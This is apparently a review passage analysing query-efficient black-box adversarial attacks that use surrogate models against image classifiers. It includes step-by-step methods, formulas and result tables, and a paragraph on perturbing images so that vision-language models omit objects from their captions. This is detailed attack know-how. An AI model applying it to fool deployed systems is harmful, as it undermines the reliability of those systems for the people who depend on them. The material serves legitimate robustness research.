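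However, part of the advantage of λ* comes from skipping queries rather than biasing them better. When λ* reaches 1, P-RGF returns v without making the fifty random queries, whereas the versions with a fixed λ make them at every step. Cheng and colleagues did not test a fixed λ with a rule for skipping queries, so their results don't separate the two effects.

The same problem affects the comparison with gradient averaging. The optimal μ for averaging never reaches 1, so Cheng and colleagues added a cut-off at μ = 1/(1 + √2), above which the attacker uses v alone. For Inception-v3, μ reaches this cut-off at α ≈ 0.0097, about half the alignment at which P-RGF stops sampling. Without tiling, averaging did slightly better than P-RGF on all three targets, which could be due to its better use of the measurements, its earlier cut-off, or both.

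Tiling saved further queries. Its savings overlap with the surrogate's, although Cheng and colleagues call the two priors orthogonal. For RGF, tiling cut the mean number of queries by 30% on Inception-v3, 50% on VGG-16 and 36% on ResNet-50, but for P-RGF it cut the mean by only 13%, 24% and 12%. Some overlap is to be expected, because tiling makes random queries more informative, so the surrogate's gradient replaces fewer of them. With 7,500 tile values and q = 50, P-RGF relies on the surrogate alone only when α exceeds 0.115·A, where A is the cosine between the gradient and its tiled version.

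Cheng and colleagues also tracked the alignment during attacks on Inception-v3. The surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start, and α and λ* both fell as the attack went on. The P-RGF estimate kept a higher cosine similarity to the true gradient than the surrogate's gradient did, so the queries mattered more in the later steps.

### Beyond a single step

P-RGF finds the best gradient estimate possible with q queries at the current image, without accounting for the number of queries used or what happens afterwards. At α = 0.01, measuring the slope along only the surrogate's gradient v takes two queries and captures 0.0100% of the squared gradient. Adding 49 random directions raises this to 0.0283% but takes 51 queries in total. Using v alone captures about nine times as much per query, yet an attacker following λ* would keep sampling random directions.

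That doesn't make it wise to follow the surrogate completely. The surrogate's errors are likely to be similar from one step to the next and to add up, unlike the errors from fresh random directions. Steps along v may also use up the increase available in that direction, which would help explain why α falls. A complete rule would account for these effects over the whole attack.

The 2021 analysis by Cheng and colleagues goes part of the way by connecting the quality of each estimate to the speed of the whole optimisation. Suppose the loss rises with slope s along a direction of length one, and M is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve. A step of length η then gains at least

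ηs − ½Mη²

The best choice, η = s/M, guarantees a gain of s²/(2M). Since s² is the squared length of the gradient times the share that the direction captures, the guaranteed gain is proportional to that share. This is a good reason to maximise the share, a goal that earlier work had mostly taken for granted.

The rest of the theory concerns minimising a smooth convex function, where the same argument applies with the signs reversed. If every step captures at least a share c on average, the expected gap between the function's value and its minimum after T steps is at most 2MR²/(c(T + 1)) with the best step size. R is the largest distance from the optimum to any point at least as good as the start. With q random directions, c is q/D, so doubling q halves the number of steps needed and leaves the total number of queries unchanged. The projection formula shows that adding a surrogate, however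 bad, never brings the captured share below q/D. At worst, the surrogate wastes one query per step, or about 2% of the total when q is 50.

The guarantee applies to the projection, not to P-RGF's own estimator, and attack losses are non-convex and optimized under constraints. The theory also doesn't predict how large α will be for a given surrogate. Cheng and colleagues can bound it only when the prior is the attacker's previous gradient estimate. If the step size is 1/M′, with M′ at least M, the squared cosine between the old estimate and the new gradient is at least (1 − M/M′)² times the squared cosine between the old estimate and the old gradient. At the best step size, M′ = M, this bound is zero, because the last step may already have made all the progress available in that direction. With shorter steps the previous estimate remains useful, which makes up for some of the slower progress.

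Targeted attacks on 500 handwritten digits went much as predicted. With the larger of two step sizes, RGF took a median of 777 queries, and projection with the previous estimate took 484. Halving the step size raised the RGF median to 1,596 but the projection median only to 572. Cheng and colleagues also built an accelerated version that uses a form of momentum and has a better guarantee for convex problems. On the digits it was about as fast as the original, with medians of 484 and 550. They suggest that the attacks ended too soon for the benefit of acceleration to show, or that the benefit doesn't carry over to non-convex losses.

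### Using the surrogate's whole loss function

A gradient describes the surrogate's loss only near one image, but the attacker can compute that loss for any image. Cheng, Miao and colleagues (2024) use the surrogate's whole loss function as the prior in *Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior*.

Bayesian optimisation keeps a statistical model of an unknown function and uses it to decide where to query next. The usual model is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions with two ingredients. One is a mean function, which gives the expected value at each point before any queries. The other is a kernel k, which determines how strongly the values at two points are correlated. Earlier attacks of this kind set the mean to zero. Cheng and colleagues set it to the surrogate's loss f′. After T queries that returned the values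 y₁, …, y_T of the target's loss f, the prediction at a new image x is

m(x) = f′(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − y′)

where y′ lists the surrogate's losses at the queried images, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and those images, and K contains the kernel values between the images themselves. The second term is a correction learned from the target, so the queries only have to reveal where the two models differ. The next query is the image within the perturbation bound that maximises m(x) plus a multiple of the model's uncertainty at x. Finding it takes computation on the surrogate but no queries.

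Cheng and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, the sum over all queries of the shortfall from the best loss within the perturbation bound. For T queries it is

‖f − f′‖ₖ · √(8Tγ_T / log(1 + σ⁻²))

The kernel norm ‖·‖ₖ measures how large and irregular a function is, γ_T depends on the kernel and the number of queries, and σ² is the noise level assumed in the model. With a zero mean, ‖f‖ₖ replaces ‖f − f′‖ₖ, so the surrogate improves this bound only if the difference between the two losses has a smaller norm than the target's loss.

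This condition is strict. If f and f′ are linear functions of equal size whose gradients have cosine α, then ‖f − f′‖ₖ² is 2 − 2α times ‖f‖ₖ², so the prior improves the bound only if α is above 0.5. Two random linear functions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so their difference is about √2 times as large as either function, and an unrelated surrogate would make the search worse than using no surrogate.

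To guard against this, Cheng and colleagues multiply the surrogate's loss by a weight w (they call it λ, but it is not the λ of P-RGF). The best weight minimises ‖f − w·f′‖ₖ and can never do worse than w = 0, which switches the surrogate off. Since f is unknown, the attacker estimates the squared norm from the queries made so far as

(y − w·y′)ᵀK⁻¹(y − w·y′)

Up to a constant, this is the negative log-likelihood of the answers as Cheng and colleagues define it, so fitting w by maximum likelihood minimises it. For a given kernel, this fit amounts to a least-squares regression of the target's losses on the surrogate's. The estimate is a lower bound on the true norm and can be rough with few queries, so the protection is weakest at the start.

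Experiments on ImageNet show how much the weight matters. Cheng and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ∞ attacks with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and at most 1,000 queries. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries over successful attacks.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF | 72.9%, 186 | 84.9%, 159 | 52.7%, 222 |
| Bayesian optimisation, no surrogate | 89.2%, 169 | 97.8%, 133 | 77.5%, 219 |
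| With surrogate, w = 1 | 60.8%, 186 | 78.7%, 136 | 43.9%, 223 |
| With surrogate, fitted w | 91.4%, 115 | 98.7%, 95 | 83.6%, 189 |

Giving the surrogate full weight lowered the success rate on Inception-v3 by 28 percentage points compared with using no surrogate, whereas using the fitted weight raised it. By the fifth iteration the fitted weight was about 0.4. It was lowest for ViT-B/16, a transformer, whose architecture differs most from the convolutional surrogate's.

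Bayesian optimisation succeeded far more often than P-RGF even without a surrogate, so most of the improvement in success rate comes from the search method. When Cheng and colleagues also reduced the dimension of the search space, adding the surrogate raised the success rate on Inception-v3 only from 94.1% to 94.4%, but cut the mean number of queries from 104 to 81.

The surrogate mattered more on CIFAR-10, where the fitted weight was about 0.8 at the fifth iteration. With a Wide ResNet as the surrogate, the attack succeeded on every image for all three targets and took 14 to 19 queries on average, compared with 81 to 93 without a surrogate. The median was 11 queries, and the first ten are random, so at least half of the images were misclassified by the first query that used the surrogate. That query is close to an ordinary transfer attack, because w is still at its initial value of 1 and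 the model has little data to correct it.

Cheng and colleagues also attacked three vision-language models, which describe images in words, using a fourth, MiniGPT-4, as the surrogate. They tried to make the caption omit the main object, and the attacker could see the probability the model assigned to the word for that object. Success rates were 90.8% to 96.7% with the fitted weight, compared with 45.8% to 79.2% without a surrogate. Here even w = 1 did better than no surrogate on all three targets.

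All of these methods need numerical scores from the target, either to measure slopes or to fit the weight on the prior. A hard-label target returns only the predicted class, so the search has to use its answers in another way.

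## What changes when the target returns only a label?

A score-based attack estimates slopes by comparing the loss at two nearby images. A hard-label target returns the same label for both images unless the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, runs between them. The difference is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show the attacker which way to move. Hard-label attacks work at the boundary instead. The attacker starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and brings it closer to the original until the distance falls below the perturbation bound.

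### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Ray search gives the attacker a continuous quantity to minimise. The attacker picks a direction θ from the original image x and finds out how far the image has to move in that direction before the target gets it wrong:

dist(θ) = the smallest t > 0 at which the target misclassifies x + t·θ/‖θ‖

In a targeted attack, t is the smallest distance along the ray at which the target returns the chosen class. Where the boundary is smooth, a small turn of the ray changes t only slightly, so t has a gradient even though the label doesn't.

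The attacker measures the distance along a ray to the decision boundary by binary search. The attacker starts with one point on the ray that the target classifies correctly and a farther one that it misclassifies, then repeatedly queries the midpoint and keeps the half in which the label changes. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a tolerance of 0.0001 on ImageNet, which takes about 17 queries if the first interval has length 10.

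OPT, an early ray-search attack, applies the RGF estimate to this distance. It runs a separate binary search for each random direction, so estimating a gradient from 200 directions takes about 3,400 queries.

### The sign trick

A later version, Sign-OPT, uses one query per direction. The attacker already knows dist(θ), so for a slightly turned ray θ + σu it queries a single image at the old distance:

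x + dist(θ)·(θ + σu)/‖θ + σu‖

If the target misclassifies this image, the boundary is closer along the new ray, and the attacker records −1. If the target still classifies it correctly, the boundary is farther away, and the attacker records +1. The attacker multiplies each direction u by its sign, adds the results, and moves θ the opposite way.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the target misclassifies it once the first pixel rises by 2. The distance along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) is 2.83. With σ = 0.1, turning the ray towards the first pixel and querying at the same distance changes the pixels by (2.13, 1.86), which the target misclassifies. Turning it towards the second pixel instead changes them by (1.86, 2.13), which the target still classifies correctly. The signed sum is (−1, 1), so the attacker turns the ray towards (1, 0), where the distance is 2.

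Ma and colleagues write that the sign trick significantly reduces the accuracy of the estimate, but their own formula suggests a modest loss. With q perpendicular random directions in D dimensions, the signs capture on average

[(2/π)(q − 1) + 1] / D

of the squared gradient, whereas exact slopes would capture q/D. The signs therefore keep about 64% of the information at roughly one seventeenth of the cost. They do this well because the slopes along random directions tend to be of similar size.

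### Surrogates in the boundary attack

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018), in *Guessing Smart*, added surrogate gradients to the boundary attack. That attack repeats two moves: a random sideways step, perpendicular to the line back to the original image, and a small step towards the original. In the biased version, the attacker takes the surrogate's gradient, removes the part along that line, and scales the rest to a vector v of length one. It then mixes v with the random step η:

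(1 − w)·η + w·v

At w = 0 the surrogate has no influence, and at w = 1 the sideways step is essentially a PGD step on the surrogate. Brunner and colleagues generally got good results with w up to 0.5 and recommend larger values for surrogates that transfer well. Since η and v are nearly perpendicular, w = 0.5 tilts the step about as strongly as λ = 0.5 does in P-RGF. However, the attacker must choose w by hand, while P-RGF derives λ from an estimate of the alignment.

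Brunner and colleagues claim that even a surrogate too weak for a transfer attack can help, because a poor gradient only slows the search. They tested this with targeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ2 bound of 25.89 and up to 15,000 queries. A PGD transfer attack using their surrogate, Inception-ResNet-v2, succeeded on only 9% of images.

Adding the surrogate raised the boundary attack's success rate from 33% to 38%, while low-frequency noise alone raised it to 57%. Combining this noise with a mask, which concentrates changes where the current image differs most from the original, raised it to 80%, and adding the surrogate to both raised it to 85%. But with 10,000 queries, adding the surrogate to the noise and mask lowered the success rate from 72% to 69% and barely changed the median number of queries (from 5,485 to 5,432). These results are weak evidence that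 the surrogate helps.

The surrogate helped more in a 2018 competition, where attackers had 1,000 queries per image against five robust models. Low-frequency noise reduced the median distance from 20.2 to 15.1, and surrogate gradients reduced it further to 9.5. Brunner and colleagues suggest that better surrogates explain the difference, since one of the two they used in the competition was adversarially trained.

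*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) introduces SQBA, which starts along the surrogate's gradient and switches to random directions once further surrogate gradients stop helping. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, SQBA fooled the target on 65.5% of ImageNet images within 100 queries, compared with 11.4% for the best of the four other attacks tested. At 1,000 queries, the figures were 80.9% and 40.8%. Against an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, SQBA's advantage nearly disappeared, with 22.5% compared with 22.1% at 1,000 queries.

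### Weighting the surrogate without scores

Ma and colleagues replace the hand-set weight with measurements. They first need the gradient of the surrogate's own ray distance, which they can't get by differentiating through a binary search. Instead, they find the distance t₀ at which the ray crosses the surrogate's boundary. They then define a margin h(θ, t), the surrogate's score for the true class minus its highest other score at x + t·θ/‖θ‖. The margin is zero at the boundary, and the implicit function theorem gives

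∇dist(θ) = −∇h(θ, t₀) / (∂h/∂t)

where ∇h is the gradient with respect to θ at the fixed distance t₀. If turning the ray lowers the margin at that distance, the boundary has moved closer. Only the direction of this gradient matters, and computing it takes no queries to the target.

Ma and colleagues offer two ways to combine the surrogate's gradient with random directions. In one, Prior-Sign-OPT, the attacker treats the surrogate's gradient as one more direction and finds only the sign of the directional derivative along it. This takes one query, but it gives even a perfect surrogate no more weight than a random direction, so with 200 directions in total, the estimate would have a cosine of only 0.07 with the true gradient.

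In Prior-OPT, the attacker uses signs to combine the random directions into a single vector. It then measures the actual slopes along that vector and along the surrogate's gradient, using a binary search for each. Weighting both by their slopes approximates the projection estimator used with scores. With one surrogate it captures on average

α² + (1 − α²)·[(2/π)(q − 2) + 1] / (D − 1)

of the squared gradient, where α is now the cosine between the two models' distance gradients. For an Inception-sized image with q = 200 and α = 0.1, Sign-OPT captures 0.048%, Prior-Sign-OPT 0.082% and Prior-OPT 1.05%.

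According to Ma and colleagues, Prior-OPT beats Sign-OPT when the alignment α satisfies α² > 2/(πD), which means α above about 0.0015 in this example. That threshold compares estimates that use the same number of directions and leaves out the queries spent on the two binary searches. If each search takes 20 queries, Sign-OPT could use those 40 queries to try more random directions, which raises the threshold to about α = 0.01. When the target returns scores, measuring the slope along the surrogate's gradient takes only one extra query, so the threshold is about α = 0.002. A label-only attacker therefore needs an alignment about five times as high.

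### Adding momentum

Ma and colleagues improve the gradient estimate, while Xu, Cheng and colleagues, in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, published in 2026, improve how the attacker uses it. Their attack, ARS-OPT, keeps a second vector m that accumulates earlier steps. In each round the attacker looks ahead to the direction

θ̃ = (1 − a)·θ + a·m

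where a is between 0 and 1, and estimates the gradient there. The new θ is a short step from θ̃ against the estimate, while m moves against a rescaled copy of it. The rescaling is needed because the estimate is a projection onto one random vector and is on average far shorter than the true gradient, by a factor of about 2,100 for an Inception-sized image with q = 200. PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients in the same way as Prior-OPT.

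Xu and colleagues prove that, for a smooth convex function, the gap to the best distance shrinks as 1/T² after T rounds, compared with (ln T)/T for a variant of Sign-OPT. The experiments are better evidence, because the proof covers an idealised version of the attack and the distance to a neural network's decision boundary is generally not convex.

The table combines untargeted results from both papers. Each cell gives the mean ℓ2 distance over 1,000 ImageNet images after 2,000 and 10,000 queries, and lower is better. When the target is Inception-v4, the first surrogate is Inception-ResNet-v2 and the second is Xception. For the other targets, the first is ResNet-50 and the second is ConViT, a transformer with some features of a convolutional network. CLIP is trained to match images with text, and Ma and colleagues turned it into a classifier by comparing each image with 1,000 class names.

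| Attack | Inception-v4 | Swin Transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 / 8.8 | 53.4 / 9.9 | 49.4 / 35.7 |
| Prior-OPT, one surrogate | 18.1 / 4.0 | 39.4 / 9.6 | 27.4 / 18.2 |
| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.4 / 3.1 | 18.0 / 4.9 | 18.1 / 10.4 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 / 9.3 | 41.9 / 7.2 | 47.4 / 24.0 |
| PARS-OPT, one surrogate | 14.0 / 3.8 | 29.3 / 5.0 | 26.2 / 11.6 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.9 / 3.1 | 12.7 / 3.2 | 18.7 / 8.4 |

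On Inception-v4, nearly all of the improvement comes from the surrogate. On Swin Transformer, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate helps Prior-OPT early on but makes almost no difference by 10,000 queries. ARS-OPT improves on Sign-OPT there without any surrogate. Momentum may not explain all of that improvement, because ARS-OPT also uses a fixed step size, while Sign-OPT searches for the best one.

The surrogates helped against CLIP even though they were trained on labelled ImageNet photographs and CLIP on pairs of images and text. Within 10,000 queries and an ℓ2 bound of 12.3, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images, while Prior-OPT succeeded on 51.4% with ResNet-50 and 89.8% with five surrogates. ARS-OPT reached 30.7%, and PARS-OPT with ResNet-50 reached 65.8%. Ma and colleagues used only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, so the results may not hold for images on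 which the models disagree.

### When the surrogate gets in the way

A surrogate can help early in an attack but hurt later. In untargeted attacks on ViT, Prior-OPT with a ResNet-50 surrogate did better than Sign-OPT after 2,000 queries (22.7 against 25.3, where lower is better) but worse after 10,000 (5.2 against 4.6).

Targeted attacks on ViT went worse. After 20,000 queries, Prior-OPT had reached 11.1 and Sign-OPT 8.3. Prior-Sign-OPT, which doesn't need the extra binary searches, reached 8.0. Ma and colleagues suggest that these searches use too many queries when α is small. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Sign-OPT had already reached 10.1 after 15,000 queries.

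Another possible cause is that the surrogate's gradient can refer to the wrong class. A ray that reaches the chosen class in the target model may never reach it in the surrogate. In that case, Ma and colleagues substitute a class that the surrogate does assign along the ray, so the gradient describes the distance to that class.

Using only the surrogate is worse still. In targeted attacks on GC ViT, another transformer, a version of Prior-OPT without random directions got stuck at a distance of about 53 within the first 1,000 queries, while Sign-OPT reached 13.2 after 20,000 queries.

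Xu and colleagues also tested ARS-OPT with random directions from a 9,408-dimensional space. In targeted attacks with 20,000 queries and no surrogate, it reached distances of 7.4 on Inception-v4 and 3.8 on Swin Transformer, the best results in their comparison. Adding one surrogate increased the distances slightly, to 7.8 and 4.3. A surrogate helps less when the attack searches a smaller space, as with tiling in score-based attacks.

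### Is the gain as large as with scores?

None of these papers tests the same attack with and without access to scores. Ma, Xu, Park and their colleagues compare their methods only with other hard-label attacks. Ma and Xu focus on the distance reached after a fixed number of queries, whereas score-based papers usually report how many queries are needed to get within a fixed distance.

Mean distances can be roughly converted to query counts because Ma, Xu and the P-RGF experiments all use the ℓ2 bound √(0.001·D). Interpolation between the reported budgets suggests that the mean distance on Inception-v4 falls to this bound after about 5,700 queries with Sign-OPT and 2,200 with Prior-OPT and one surrogate, a saving of 61%. On Swin Transformer, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the counts are about 8,100 and 7,300, a saving of 10%. P-RGF saved 43% to 61% of queries in its ℓ2 tests.

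A well-matched surrogate may therefore save a similar share of queries with labels as with scores. The comparison is loose because the targets and surrogates differ, and because the query count at which the mean distance reaches the bound isn't the mean number of queries to success. The attack still appears to need more queries overall with labels. P-RGF averaged 745 queries on Inception-v3, about a third of the Prior-OPT figure for Inception-v4.

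Brunner and colleagues compare their median of 5,432 queries with the 11,550 that Ilyas and colleagues reported for a targeted attack with scores. But Brunner's ℓ2 bound of 25.89 is looser than Ilyas's ℓ∞ bound of 0.05, because it allows every change that the ℓ∞ bound allows and many others. The surrogate also accounts for almost none of the difference, since the median without it was 5,485.

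## Is it enough to try surrogate gradients one after another?

P-RGF uses most of its queries to estimate the gradient before moving the image. If the target returns scores, the attacker can skip the estimate, take a step in a direction supplied by a surrogate, and keep the step if the target's loss rises. This approach grew out of attacks that still estimated gradients but took their search directions from surrogates.

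### Surrogate gradients inside the bandit attack

The bandit attack by Ilyas and colleagues tests a random direction in each round. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) tests a surrogate's gradient instead. The attacker keeps a running estimate g of the target's gradient, starting from zero, and repeats three steps.

1. Pick one of a few surrogates at random and compute its loss gradient u at the current image.
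2. Turn the guess slightly towards u and slightly away from it, which gives g + τu and g − τu. Scale both to length one and query the target at a small distance δ from the image along each. The two losses L₊ and L₋ give

   Δ = [(L₊ − L₋) / (τδ)] · u

3. Add a multiple of Δ to g, move the image a fixed step along the signs of g, and clip the result to the perturbation bound.

Each round takes two queries, no matter how many surrogates there are. Yan and colleagues also tried mixing the gradients of all five surrogates in every round, which took much more computation and barely changed the query counts.

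The guess can only be a combination of surrogate gradients, so the attack gets stuck if the target's gradient lies mostly outside the space those gradients span. To widen that space, Yan and colleagues use dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units, and layer dropping, which skips whole blocks of a residual network. Each altered copy has a different gradient, so one surrogate can supply many directions. The share dropped starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per round until it reaches 50%.

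Dropout mainly reduces failures. In attacks on a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, with surrogates trained on only 2,000 images, it cut the failure rate from 9.6% to 0.3% but raised the median number of queries from 48 to 60. With much better surrogates, failures fell from 1.4% to 0.2%, but the mean number of queries rose from 59 to 111, because varying the directions wastes queries when the original ones already work.

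On ImageNet, Yan and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries, using three small ResNets trained on images outside the targets' training set. Each cell gives the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks, and the failure rate.

| Target | NES | Bandits, both priors | Subspace Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 1,427 / 800 / 19.3% | 887 / 222 / 4.2% | 462 / 96 / 1.1% |
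| PNASNet | 2,182 / 1,300 / 38.5% | 1,437 / 552 / 12.1% | 680 / 160 / 4.2% |
| SENet | 1,759 / 900 / 17.9% | 1,055 / 300 / 6.4% | 456 / 66 / 1.9% |

Compared with the bandit attack, the surrogates cut the mean number of queries by 48% to 57% and the median by 57% to 78%. The two reductions differed more in targeted attacks on the CIFAR-10 network, where the median fell from 1,510 to 690 but the mean only from 5,003 to 4,360, because the surrogates saved few queries on the hardest images compared with typical ones.

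Yan and colleagues motivate their attack with the idea that the search problem has fewer dimensions than the image. As evidence, they ran the bandit attack inside random subspaces of CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions and found that the results barely changed above 500 dimensions. But the result would look the same if the gradient had no preferred directions. A random 500-dimensional subspace keeps about 16% of any gradient's squared length, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.4, and an attack can do well with a much lower cosine. In their more convincing second experiment, the gradients of up to nine surrogates captured more of the target's gradient than random directions did, and attacks restricted to those gradients failed less often.

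### Directions that change the scores

Dropout alters the surrogate to get new directions. Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, leave the surrogate as it is and take the gradient of something other than its loss. Their method, output-diversified sampling (ODS), uses the direction

d = ∇(w·f(x)) / ‖∇(w·f(x))‖

where f(x) is the list of the surrogate's class scores and w is a list of random weights between −1 and 1, one for each class. A step along d raises a random mixture of scores. The attacker doesn't need to know the true class to compute it.

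Random pixel noise hardly changes a classifier's output, so an attacker learns little from sampling it. Tashiro and colleagues used ResNet-50 as the target and VGG-19 as the surrogate, and measured the mean distance between the target's outputs for different samples. It was 0.79 with ODS and 0.07 with Gaussian noise. Surrogates with random weights didn't produce diverse outputs, so the effect depends on what the surrogate has learned.

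ODS can replace random sampling in many attacks. With four surrogates and ResNet-50 as the target, it cut SimBA's mean query count from 909 to 242 in untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 in targeted ones. In the hard-label boundary attack, the median ℓ2 distance after 10,000 queries fell from 4.30 to 0.57.

Tashiro and colleagues also used ODS directions in RGF and compared the result with P-RGF, with ResNet-34 as the only surrogate. In ℓ2 attacks, RGF with ODS needed fewer queries on average than P-RGF, with 133 against 211 in untargeted attacks and 1,043 against 2,296 in targeted ones. Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, attribute most of the untargeted advantage to different parameter settings. Even with four surrogates, RGF with ODS averaged 78 queries in untargeted ℓ∞ attacks, more than the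 60 for Square Attack, which uses no surrogate.

### From 268,203 dimensions to 1,000

The Jacobian, a matrix J with one row per class, helps explain why ODS directions are better than random ones. Each row is the gradient of that class's score. For a small change d to the image,

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + J·d

If d is perpendicular to every row, J·d is zero and, to this approximation, no score changes. Only the part of d in the space spanned by the rows affects the scores. This is the row space, which Lord and colleagues call the coimage. Inception-v3 has 268,203 inputs and 1,000 classes, so its row space has at most 1,000 dimensions. Changes to the input in the remaining 267,203 or more dimensions don't change the scores, to the same approximation.

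Every ODS direction is a weighted sum of the rows, so it lies in the surrogate's row space, but the attacker needs the target's gradient. Let c be the cosine between that gradient and its projection onto the surrogate's row space. If ODS directions were spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between a typical one and the target's gradient would be c/√1000, or about 0.032c. The typical cosine for a random direction in the full space is 0.0019, so ODS would do better than random directions when c is above 0.06.

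Like any random subspace, a randomly placed 1,000-dimensional one would neither save nor waste queries, so the savings depend on how much the two models' row spaces overlap.

### Gradient first, coimage second

Lord and colleagues try the surrogates' loss gradients first and use ODS only when all of them fail. They call the attack GFCS, for "Gradient First, Coimage Second". In untargeted attacks the loss is the margin

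L(x) = f_t(x) − f_s(x)

where s is the class that the target ranks first and t the class it ranks second. The attacker reads s and t from the target's answer but uses the surrogate's scores for those two classes to compute the gradient. The attack then goes as follows.

1. Put all the surrogates in a pool.
2. Draw a surrogate at random, remove it from the pool, and scale its loss gradient at the current image to length one. If the pool is empty, pick any surrogate and draw an ODS direction from it.
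3. Take a step of length 2.0 along the direction, project the result back into the perturbation bound, and query the target. If the target's loss hasn't risen, try the opposite step.
4. If either step raised the loss, keep it and refill the pool. Otherwise leave the image unchanged. Go back to step 2 until the target misclassifies the image or the query budget runs out.

The margin's gradient is an ODS direction with weight 1 on class t, −1 on class s and 0 on the rest. The two parts of the attack therefore differ only in how they choose the weights. P-RGF can also follow a surrogate's gradient without random sampling, but it first uses queries to estimate how well that gradient aligns with the true one. GFCS tests the gradient by stepping along it, so a successful step can need just one query.

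The following example has one surrogate and two dimensions, and the image may move at most 4 units from the original. The target's loss starts at −3 and rises by 0.6 per unit along the first axis and 0.8 along the second. The attack succeeds when the loss is above zero. The surrogate's gradient always points along the first axis, so its alignment with the target's gradient is 0.6. The ODS direction happens to be (0, −1).

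| Query | Step | Change to the image after projection | Target's loss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | (0, 0) | −3.00 | Starting point |
| 2 | Gradient, forwards | (2, 0) | −1.80 | Keep |
| 3 | Gradient, forwards | (4, 0) | −0.60 | Keep |
| 4 | Gradient, forwards | (4, 0) | −0.60 | Reject |
| 5 | Gradient, backwards | (2, 0) | −1.80 | Reject |
| 6 | ODS, forwards | (3.58, −1.79) | −2.28 | Reject |
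| 7 | ODS, backwards | (3.58, 1.79) | 0.58 | Misclassified |

The gradient fails at queries 4 and 5 despite its very high alignment of 0.6, because the attack has already gone as far as it can in that direction. Without the ODS step, the attack would repeat those two queries until the budget ran out. When the loss is nearly linear and the attack is well inside the bound, a step with one of the two signs raises the loss unless the slope is zero. Both signs therefore fail mainly when the loss curves noticeably over a step or when the bound restricts the step.

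### How far the gradients get alone

Lord and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images per target model, with a bound of √(0.001·D) and a budget of 10,000 queries. They used either a single surrogate, ResNet-152, or a set of four: VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2.

| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate, median queries | 6 | 4 | 18 |
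| One surrogate, success rate | 99.90% | 99.85% | 98.60% |
| One surrogate, success rate without ODS | 58.55% | 75.90% | 38.25% |
| Four surrogates, success rate | 100% | 99.95% | 99.40% |
| Four surrogates, success rate without ODS | 98.65% | 96.50% | 80.20% |

In six queries, the median, the attack can take at most six steps, with a total length of at most 12. The bound for VGG-16 is 12.3, so for half of the images the attack ended before the bound could limit it. The long steps partly explain these low query counts, since SimBA with ODS also became much faster when Lord and colleagues used steps of length 2.0.

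Removing ODS lowers the success rate by 41 percentage points on VGG-16 and 60 on Inception-v3, but the median query count reflects little of this contribution. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the median is the same with and without ODS because the surrogate gradients alone succeed on more than half of the images. On images that needed both kinds of direction, the ODS steps took roughly ten times as many queries as the gradient steps, as one would expect if a typical ODS direction has a cosine similarity of at most about 0.03 with the target's gradient.

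Lord and colleagues write that the attack rarely runs out of gradients to try. This is true with four surrogates on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, but with one surrogate on Inception-v3 the attack ran out on most images. They also choose not to report mean query counts, because a few images that need very many queries distort the mean. But an attacker with thousands of images to alter has to make those queries too, and multiplying the mean by the number of images would give the total.

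With four surrogates, the median number of queries on Inception-v3 fell from 18 to nine. Inception-v3 is the best target for judging the benefit of several surrogates because none of them belongs to its family. The rise on VGG-16 from 58.55% to 98.65% without ODS could be partly due to VGG-19, which is closely related to the target.

Surrogate gradients alone are enough less often in targeted attacks, where GFCS maximises the log-probability of the target class. Even with four surrogates, GFCS needed ODS on more than half of 1,000 images. It still used far fewer queries than SimBA with ODS alone.

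### Is transfer easy because networks are alike?

Lord and colleagues call surrogate-based attacks "easy" and attribute this to the networks learning similar functions. The high success rates are poor evidence for this explanation, because RGF succeeds nearly as often without a surrogate under the same ℓ2 bound and budget. The low query counts are better evidence, but they don't require the networks to be very similar. In the sign experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a pattern with a cosine of about 0.2 fooled a classifier on most images in a single step. Two gradients with that cosine share only 4% of their squared length, though that is far more than chance would give.

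An alternative explanation is that some directions fool classifiers on almost any image, in which case a good fixed list of directions would do as well as a surrogate. Lord and colleagues tested this by running SimBA with four such lists:

- single pixels
- the cosine waves of the DCT
- the principal components of ordinary images
- the principal components of adversarial directions, which they computed from surrogate gradients at many images and sorted by importance

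The components of ordinary images did better than single pixels, and those of adversarial directions did better still. But the adversarial components only matched the cosine waves and sometimes did slightly worse. GFCS needed far fewer queries than any of them.

The fourth list also comes from surrogate gradients, so its main weakness is that it is the same for every image, whereas GFCS recomputes the gradient after each successful step. A surrogate is therefore useful mostly for information about the current image, which supports the claim that the networks respond to similar features there. The failure of ODS with random-weight surrogates supports the same claim. The test is weaker evidence on whether an attacker needs a surrogate at all, since it includes only SimBA with fixed lists and leaves out searches such as Square Attack.

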